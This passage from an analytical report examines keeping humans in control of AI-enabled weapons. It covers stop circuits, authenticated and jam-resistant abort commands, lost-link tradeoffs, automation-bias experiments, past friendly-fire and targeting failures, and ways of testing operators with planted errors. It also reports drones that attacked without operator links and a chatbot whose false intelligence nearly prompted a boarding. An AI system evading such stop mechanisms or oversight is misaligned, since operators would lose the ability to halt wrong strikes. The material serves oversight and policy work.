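Independence matters even more if the software can change in service. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary by Ayeza Areej of an Islamabad think tank, points out that some AI systems keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour may drift from what testers certified. She asks for reliable means to deactivate them. That would require keeping the stop circuit out of reach of anything the system can modify.

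Rocket and missile ranges have long used separate hardware of this kind. A flight termination system carries its own receivers and power supply, and on command it shuts off the engine or destroys the vehicle. For commercial launches that could cause serious harm, US licensing rules require a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Directive 3000.09 and the three Senate bills contain no comparable numerical standard for an off switch.

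The comparison with weapons has limits. A range officer usually has clear radio reception, nobody jamming the signal, and empty sea or desert below the weapon. Destroying a munition over a town could cause the harm the stop was meant to prevent. The Cipher Brief puts the price of some one-way attack drones at as little as $400, and a force buying them by the million is unlikely to pay for duplicate receivers on each.

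A stop can also work but take effect slowly. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in April 2023, the onboard termination system fired its charges, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. A test of the munition's stop command should measure how long the munition takes to become harmless, since an acknowledgement shows only that the command arrived.

**Forged and jammed commands.** An enemy who could forge the stop command could stop every munition in the air. The usual protection is a secret key. The operator's equipment uses the key to compute a short code from each message, and the munition repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match. Each message also carries a counter, so that the munition can reject a genuine stop command that an enemy has recorded and replayed. The enemy will recover some munitions intact,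 so each should have its own key. The HALO Act's call for anti-tamper mechanisms could cover a key that erases itself when someone opens the casing.

These checks can make a munition reject a genuine stop command if it has the wrong key or its counter is out of step. Because a missed stop may kill people, while a false stop usually wastes one munition, the designer has reason to set looser checks for stop commands than for attack commands. For example, any operator in the unit might be able to stop a munition, but only the assigned operator could send it to attack.

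A secret key does not protect against jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the message. But the stop command is much shorter than the video, so it can be sent at a lower bit rate, which makes it harder to jam. Suppose the video needs 2 million bits per second and the stop message is 100 bits long. Sent at 200 bits per second, the message takes the 0.5 s already in the budget. At the same transmitter power, each of its bits carries 10,000 times as much energy as a bit of video, so a jammer would in principle need 10,000 times as much power to block it as to block the video. An operator who lost the video could then still call off the attack.

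**Limits that need no link.** A timer in the separate circuit can disarm the munition after 30 minutes, with or without a radio link. A limit on area is harder to enforce because it depends on the munition's position estimate, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to mislead a small helicopter drone in a demonstration at White Sands, New Mexico. Suppose the munition loses GPS and its position estimate drifts by 100 m a minute. After five minutes the estimate could be off by 500 m, so the munition should stay 500 m inside every edge of its square. That shrinks the search area from 100 to 81 square km.

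Launch ranges already use automatic limits like these. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets have carried a computer that compares the flight path with preset limits and can end the flight without a command from the ground.

The arming circuit should fail safe by needing a continuous signal to stay armed, so that a dead battery, a cut wire or a crashed computer leaves the warhead unarmed. That default would be wrong for a ship's defensive gun, which the crew needs most while under attack.

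### Swarms and headquarters software

Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and coordinated among themselves when to strike. Suppose three of the invented munitions dive at the same moment, each 12 s from impact, and a single operator must spend 7 s on each in turn. The operator can stop the first after 8 s, but a stop for the second would arrive after 15 s, 3 s after impact.

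A single command to stop the whole group solves the timing problem, but it calls off two good attacks to prevent one bad one. It also has to reach every member. If each of ten munitions has an independent 95% chance of receiving the command, all ten receive it only about 60% of the time. The operator needs an acknowledgement from each munition and has to know which ones have not sent one.

In a more dependable arrangement, each munition's permission to attack expires unless it keeps receiving a renewal signal. The operator stops the group by no longer sending the signal, and a munition that misses the last message stops too. This also makes it very easy for an enemy to stop the group by jamming the signal, as it is with a single munition that aborts when its link fails.

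Decision-support software gives people more time, because its recommendations pass through a staff before anyone fires. But the headquarters may no longer be able to work without it. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in early 2026, about one every 86 s, and Areej credits AI-assisted systems with helping it keep up that pace. A commander who found a fault in such software in the first hour would have to either keep using it or lose most of the tempo the plan depended on.

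Ukraine's Avengers software, which finds enemy equipment in video, is built into Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to run their operations. If the only way to stop Avengers were to take down Delta, few commanders would do it. Each function should therefore have its own off switch, so that staff can turn off the recommendations but keep the map and the messages. It would also help to keep the previous version ready to reload, and to have staff practise working by hand often enough that they can fall back on it. In an exercise, an umpire could switch the software off without warning and see how many targets the staff can still process.

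### What the munition does when the link drops

A designer has to decide in advance what the munition will do when it loses its link to the operator. It can continue the mission, loiter until the link returns, return to a recovery point, or abort, which means disarming and coming down. The designer also has to decide how long the signal must be missing before the link counts as lost. If the limit is half a second, a munition set to abort will do so every time it passes behind a hill. If the limit is 5 s, most of a 6 s dive will be over before the munition responds.

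Suppose that 20 of 1,000 engagements would be wrong and 980 valid. Suppose also that the link is up for 80% of engagements, operators notice 70% of the errors they could see, 90% of their stops arrive in time, and they never stop a valid attack by mistake. All these figures are illustrative.

If the munition continues its attack without a link, the override prevents 20 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 wrong engagements, or about 10, and about 10 remain. If the munition aborts instead, it carries out none of the 200 attacks that fall during outages. This prevents another 4 wrong engagements, leaving about 6, but also prevents 196 valid ones.

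Loitering gives an intermediate result. If half the outages end while the munition still has fuel and the target is still there, about 7 wrong engagements remain and the force loses 98 valid ones.

| Lost-link behaviour | Wrong engagements left | Valid engagements lost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | About 10 | 0 | Nobody can stop an error during an outage |
| Loiter, then abort | About 7 | 98 | The target may leave, and the munition is exposed while it waits |
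| Return | About 6 | 196 | It must save fuel for the trip, and may lead the enemy to its launch site |
| Abort | About 6 | 196 | The force loses the munition |

Aborting when the link fails gives up 49 valid engagements for every wrong one it prevents. This ratio reflects the mix of 980 valid and 20 wrong engagements, and it holds however often the link fails, as long as errors are no more common during outages. If jamming and decoys come together, so that 10 of the 20 errors fall in the 200 engagements without a link, aborting gives up only 19 valid engagements per error prevented. Continuing would then leave almost 14 wrong engagements instead of 10.

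A commander who loses 196 valid attacks will probably try to replace them. Getting back to 980 valid engagements would take 1,250 attempts instead of 1,000, and wrong engagements would rise from about 6 to about 7.4. That is still better than the 10 without aborts, but the gain from aborting is smaller than it appears in the table.

Aborting when the link is lost also lets anyone with a strong enough jammer stop the munition, however carefully the stop command is authenticated. The heavier the jamming, the harder it is to insist on an abort. If the link is up for only 20% of engagements, munitions that abort without it make 196 of 980 possible valid attacks. Munitions that continue make all 980, along with about 17 wrong ones, so their operators prevent hardly any errors. A rule requiring live supervision in those conditions would either ground most of the munitions or make supervision nominal.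 The HALO Act's lost-communications clause, read strictly, appears to require grounding them.

### Jamming in Ukraine

There appears to be no public figure for how often drone operators in Ukraine have a working link, and the indirect evidence available does not show whether it is closer to 20% or 80%. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates Russia's defences against drones as the most formidable in the world and describes short-range jammers as now common on Russian vehicles and positions. UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones* quotes Bronk, who wrote the RUSI piece, as finding that "only a small fraction" of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets. Guns, nets and armour also stop drones, so that fraction does not measure link loss.

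The best numbers are for a different weapon, GMLRS, a guided rocket that steers by satellite and inertial navigation. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian military data, given to RUSI researchers, showing that nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023-2024 and often only about 8% in 2025. Interception and jamming each account for some of the fall. The jamming disrupts satellite navigation rather than contact with an operator, since no operator steers the rocket. Still, the figures show how far an enemy can degrade a weapon's performance in three years, which matters for an area limit that relies on GPS.

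Both sides have responded to jamming by moving more navigation and target selection on board their drones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain because Ukraine jams GPS so effectively. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. This is the "continue" behaviour in the table, although the short item gives no figures and describes no particular attacks.

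Besides avoiding jamming, doing without a link can also protect drone operators, because the drone no longer needs a pilot nearby. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect.

The claim that Ukraine has already used drones to kill without any link to an operator comes from one New Scientist article, published on 10 June 2026, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his account that, in a one-off test in 2024,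 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator Mode", set to attack whatever they found. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and a weapon without a link may leave no video or operator log to check, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody watched the attacks, so the deaths are inferred from observations on later flights, in a place where artillery or ordinary drones could also have killed the men. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. A second Small Wars Journal article reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

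Later versions are unclear about why the drones had no link. Areej writes that they "were cut off" from it, which sounds like jamming. But Kokhanovskyy said "There is no connection to the drone at all", so the Ukrainians apparently sent them out without one on purpose. If his account is accurate, the main safeguard was the choice of area, and that was a poor safeguard if, as he said, "Everything it sees will be killed".

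The evidence for the second case, the Zaporizhzhia drone, is better. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, posted that a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, had struck a Ukrainian site, and that the drone had no control antenna. Two days later he wrote that Russia was using this version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave protection, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

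On 6 July a Molniya killed three civilians near a gas station in the city. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, Ukrainian officials and experts said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence for autonomy. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and drones from these attacks carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signals. Investigators said the computer was unencrypted, so they could read its terrain images and code showing what it had been trained to attack.

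The Times confirmed part of this independently. Its reporters saw two other drones from the Russian tests and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified as its Jetson Orin model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so the claims about its missing antenna and the contents of its computer come only from Ukrainian officials. The computer alone proves little, since a drone could use the same hardware to navigate or to follow a target that a pilot had picked.

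It is also unclear whether the software's choice of target caused the deaths, because the drone crashed into a wall on its way in and never reached the tanks. Someone could even argue that the drone was semi-autonomous under the US definition, because people had already chosen the gas station and its tanks could count as a "specific target group". An override might not have saved anyone. Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at gas stations, so the operator would not have wanted to call off the attack.

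Ukraine has also been testing weapons of this kind. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The Times so on the record, and his statement is firmer evidence than Kokhanovskyy's claim. According to Meduza, the tests took place in Russian-held Crimea, with no reported deaths. Testing these weapons does not strictly contradict Ukraine's official position that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person.

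## Whether the person at the switch catches the errors

The estimate that an override would prevent about 10 of the hypothetical munition's 20 wrong engagements assumed that operators notice 70% of the errors they could see. Engineers can measure the radio link and timing on a test range, but the 70% is much harder to know because it depends on how people behave.

### Telling a real override from a nominal one

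An override works if the operator stops wrong engagements much more often than valid ones. An operator who never presses abort stops none of either kind. One who aborts one attack in ten at random stops 10% of both kinds, which has the same effect as launching fewer munitions. Both operators would satisfy a rule that requires "a means for human intervention", although neither adds any judgment.

Before running any test, an inspector can check for warning signs, such as operators who lack information that could reveal a mistake, who need a superior's permission to stop an attack, or who never refuse an engagement. If the machine got 20 engagements in 1,000 wrong in its own tests, a log of 5,000 approvals should include about 100 errors. If the log has no refusals, either the operators missed all of those errors or the machine is far better than its test results.

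Outsiders rarely have such logs. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine about Lavender, software that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The magazine reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting to argue that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. No public figure appears to exist for how many of Lavender's wrong recommendations the reviewers rejected. That figure would help settle the argument more than the length of each review.

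### What experiments find

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

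Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Trust seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and then fall as knowledge grows. These percentages measure how much people relied on the advice. Only part of that reliance was a mistake, since the AI was right about half the time.

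In a 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues examined how often people switched to an AI's answer when it was wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which suggests they paid attention to evidence of reliability.

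The survey does not show that a trained operator would catch 92% of a weapon's errors. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while a person supervising the munition sees its choice first. The survey took about 12 minutes, and the AI was wrong so often that nobody had to stay alert for a rare mistake. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft unaided and then saw the AI make the same mistake would not count as biased, because the cadet had not changed answers, but the same error while supervising a weapon would have let it hit the wrong target.

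Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials they counted. Operators who did this with a weapon would call off many valid attacks. But the figure probably overstates the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Without that filter, 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions would produce about 524 trials. They counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

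**Vigilance.** In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The munition's 2% error rate is close to the 1% condition.

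In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did a simulated flying task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about 80% when its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate.

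A more reliable weapon may therefore have a less effective supervisor. Suppose engineers halve the munition's errors from 20 to 10 in 1,000, but operators then notice 40% of them instead of 70%. Since operators don't stop every error they notice, the number of errors that get through falls from about 10 to about 7. It would have fallen to 5 if the operators had stayed as alert as before.

**Skill loss.** Operators may also get worse at recognising targets if software usually does it for them. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, in a 2025 *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* study of Polish clinics that had adopted an AI aid for colonoscopy. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted the aid, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

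### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both of its crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

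In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. With about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by the practice of defaulting to automated settings.

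After the shootdowns, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, led a review of its operators' performance. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, he counted 11 US Patriot engagements in the invasion, two of them against friendly jets. He blamed designers who had automated the system without thinking enough about what the crew would still have to do, and training that was mostly rehearsed drills. In his view, the power to veto a launch means little if the operator lacks the expertise to question the system's decisions.

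On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members wrongly reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. The inquiry attributed these errors to stress and to a tendency to fit information to an expected attack.

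Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output, and write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that the recorded data were largely right and the crew misread them.

The munition's operators could also intervene wrongly. If they tried to abort 5% of the valid attacks they could see, and the same 90% of their commands arrived in time, they would stop about 35 valid attacks for every 10 wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile, because a mistaken abort usually does much less harm than a mistaken strike. An operator who has only an abort button cannot start an attack, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* could order a launch.

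### The Chinese ship and the Minab school

Two incidents from the 2026 war with Iran involved software that gave people information rather than a weapon that chose its own targets.

CNN reported on 18 September that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries AFP's summary, says CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), all four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

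By this account, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts. Its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

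CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. It is also unclear what prompted the officials to look again, which matters because their second look is reassuring only if it was a routine check rather than luck.

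If the account is accurate, the human check worked, but very late. The standard format probably made the error harder to catch by hiding how the analyst reached the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

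On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

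The explanation of how it happened is less well supported. It comes mainly from unnamed officials describing a Pentagon inquiry that had not been released. Several outlets repeat the details, but they credit the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

The officials say that the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military compound by about 2017, and a football field the following year. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

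Zee News reports that the staff used Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

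Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The newspaper adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

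These claims are compatible. Maven may have worked as designed, and a person may have approved the target, while the staff skipped a check because they mistakenly believed the software was doing it. Palantir says finding bad data was not its job, so in that case nobody was doing it. The evidence so far supports counting overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with an old database entry, a rushed schedule and cuts to the civilian-harm teams. It does not show that the school would have survived if the staff had worked without Maven, because they would have started from the same database.

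### When the same picture fools both

At Minab, the people approving the target and the software they used apparently relied on the same outdated record. Human review adds little if it uses the same information as the software.

The munition has this problem too. Some of its errors will be obvious to a person, such as labeling a farm tractor as a tank, but a person will make some of the same errors. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, for example, so an operator watching the munition's video may be no better than the software at telling friendly tanks from enemy ones.

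Suppose that 5 of the 20 wrong engagements are obvious errors and 15 involve look-alikes. If operators notice 70% of the obvious errors and one in six of the look-alike errors, they notice 6 of the 20, or 30%. After allowing for lost links and late stops, the override prevents about 4 wrong engagements instead of 10, and about 16 remain.

Better software could further reduce the share of errors the operator notices, because the errors a person can see at a glance are probably the easiest for engineers to fix. If engineers eliminated all 5 obvious errors, the operator would prevent only about 2 of the remaining 15. The weapon would be safer than before, but supervising it would have lost most of its benefit.

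People can fool each other in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the gunners to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. The three sources had agreed, but the snipers and gunners were probably looking at the same men, and the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy. Ramos uses the incident to argue that people should stay in charge of lethal decisions in close combat, although he accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions.

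An operator is more useful when they have information that the machine lacks. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles to be false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. For the munition, this information could be a live map of friendly vehicles, a second camera at a different angle, or a list of schools and hospitals that someone other than the targeting staff keeps up to date. Any of these would help much more than a larger screen showing the same video.

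### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors operators catch is to plant some. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags during screeners' normal shifts and records how many the screeners find.

For the munition, testers could feed recorded and staged engagements to operators in a realistic exercise, using the real controls, a normal workload and a full shift. The operators would know that some engagements were wrong, but not how many or when. Testers would record three things:

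- the share of wrong engagements that operators try to stop;
- the share of valid engagements that they stop by mistake;
- the time from lock-on to each stop command, including the slow ones.

The result depends largely on which errors testers plant. If they plant only buses and ambulances, they will measure only how well operators catch obvious mistakes. They should start with errors the software made in trials, then add look-alikes an enemy could produce. In an illustrative case, operators catch 35 of 50 planted errors, split as follows:

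| Planted errors | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to a person | 30 of 35 | 86% | 70% to 95% |
| Look-alikes | 5 of 15 | 33% | 12% to 62% |
| All | 35 of 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

The 95% interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For all 50 errors it runs from about 55% to 82%, so the override would prevent between 8 and 12 of the munition's 20 wrong engagements. But the overall figure applies only if combat produces the same mix of errors as the test. If most combat errors are look-alikes, the 33% rate is more relevant, and 15 trials are too few to estimate it well. The true uncertainty is also greater than the table shows because the test used the same few operators repeatedly, and one unusually good operator could account for many of the catches.

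Errors in the test should also be about as rare as in service. If 2% of engagements contain an error, a test with 50 errors needs 2,500 engagements. At one engagement a minute, ten operators could finish them in just over four hours each. Putting errors in half the engagements would cut the total to 100, but Wolfe's results suggest that it would make the operators look better than they are. Even the longer test is busier than a real watch in which nothing happens for hours, so testers should also run some long, quiet shifts and plant an error near the end.

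Mistaken vetoes need the same attention. If operators stopped 2% of the 2,450 valid engagements, they would make 49 mistaken vetoes while catching 35 errors. The override would still be a real check, because they would stop 70% of the errors and only 2% of the valid engagements. If they stopped 60% of both, they would catch nearly as many errors but show no ability to tell errors from valid engagements.

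### Whether better design can repair supervision

Supporters of human supervision can reply that most of these failures come from bad interfaces, poor training and too much work, all of which a military can fix. Some evidence supports each remedy.

The case for training rests mainly on the West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. Cadets also differ from civilians in selection and motivation, and they did the task in 2025, three years after the civilians. A stronger study would randomly assign half of a group of operators to extra practice at catching the software's mistakes, then test all of them with planted errors a few months later.

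Interfaces can probably help people catch errors by making them check for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that this works better than giving people explanations, which can increase misplaced trust. So although the close-up with the software's label could save the munition's operator time, it might also make the operator more likely to accept a wrong identification. One alternative is to show the close-up first, ask the operator what it shows, and then reveal the label. That takes longer, so testers should try both versions with planted errors before choosing.

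Limiting the workload has good experimental support, since Parasuraman's participants caught nearly all failures when monitoring was their only job. But it is the remedy commanders are least likely to keep to in a war, because it slows the attack. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI systems in that war had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that militaries are deploying such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. A written limit, such as one munition per operator or a minimum review time per target, would at least make a commander's violations visible.

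None of these remedies gives the operator information that is missing from the screen. A well-trained, rested person looking at one target an hour could still have approved the Minab strike from the old database entry. To prevent that, someone has to look for evidence from outside the targeting system, as the civilian-harm teams were supposed to do.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Zee News, citing one unnamed person, reports that it has already found some anomalies. The feature could catch a contradiction between two records that Maven holds, but not a 2019 note in a system that Maven cannot read. It might also encourage the same overreliance, because the software now does some of the checking for stale data that staff had wrongly assumed it was doing. The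 Pentagon could test for this by planting outdated entries in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch with the feature on, with it off, and when the feature misses an entry.

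## Choosing the reliability threshold

Once testers know how often a weapon errs and how many of its errors the operators catch, someone still has to decide how low the error rate must fall before the weapon can run without operators. US policy does not settle this. In NSPM-11, the White House gave officials until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, but it set no failure rate to test against. To set a usable number, a drafter must decide which failures count, what to divide them by, where the weapon will operate and what it has to outperform. Some of these choices can change the number a hundredfold.

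### Which failures count

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 text lists the causes the Pentagon had in mind, including human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. A reliability threshold should cover failures from all of these causes. If a manufacturer could exclude errors caused by jamming, the reliability figure would omit some of the most likely errors in a war.

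The word "unintended" is still too narrow. If an operator tells the invented loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles and it hits an armoured ambulance marked with a red cross, it has arguably done what the operator asked, but the attack is unlawful. A count of wrong engagements includes this attack, because "wrong" also covers targets that the operator could not lawfully attack.

A single total for wrong engagements can fall even as attacks on civilians increase. Suppose the munition's 20 wrong engagements in 1,000 consist of 8 against civilian vehicles, 4 against friendly forces and 8 against wrecks already destroyed by another weapon (all illustrative). A software update then stops the attacks on wrecks but raises the number of civilian vehicles hit to 12. The total falls from 20 to 16, but attacks on civilian vehicles rise by half. Separate limits for civilians and friendly forces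 would expose this. The limit for wrecks can be looser, since hitting one mostly wastes a munition.

Missed targets need a limit too, but for a different reason. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible errors of a weapon that attacks only if both its operator and its software classify the target as unprotected. Such a weapon harms a protected person only if both are wrong, but it misses a valid target if either one mistakes it for something protected. Each added check therefore reduces wrong engagements and increases missed targets. A minimum detection rate would keep a manufacturer from passing by building a munition that rarely attacks. The rate matters little in deciding whether to keep the operator, though, because an operator who can only abort cannot make the munition attack a tank it has overlooked.

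The error count should include errors that an operator stops. If the supervised munition picks 20 wrong targets and its operators stop 10, a log of completed strikes contains 10 errors, but without supervision it would contain 20. Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would do this by creating an incident repository that includes cases where a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

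### Why the unit matters

Suppose the munition's software detects 99% of the armoured vehicles it sees and falsely flags 0.2% of other vehicles, and that it attacks whatever it flags. The table shows the results after a large number of these munitions have together seen 1,000 vehicles, first near the front, where one vehicle in ten is a target, and then near a town, where one in a hundred is. The hourly figures assume each munition sees 20 vehicles an hour. All the inputs are illustrative.

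| | Near the front | Near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | 100 | 10 |
| Targets attacked | 99 | 9.9 |
| Other vehicles attacked | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Wrong engagements per vehicle seen | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| Wrong engagements per flight hour | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Share of engagements that are wrong | About 2% | About 17% |

The software works equally well in both places. It attacks about two harmless vehicles in every 1,000 vehicles it encounters, but near the town it finds only a tenth as many tanks, so mistakes make up a much larger share of its attacks there. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the munition leaves 99.8% of harmless vehicles alone, even though one in six of its strikes near the town hits a harmless vehicle.

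The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show the same effect. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, compared with 41,000 friendly flights.

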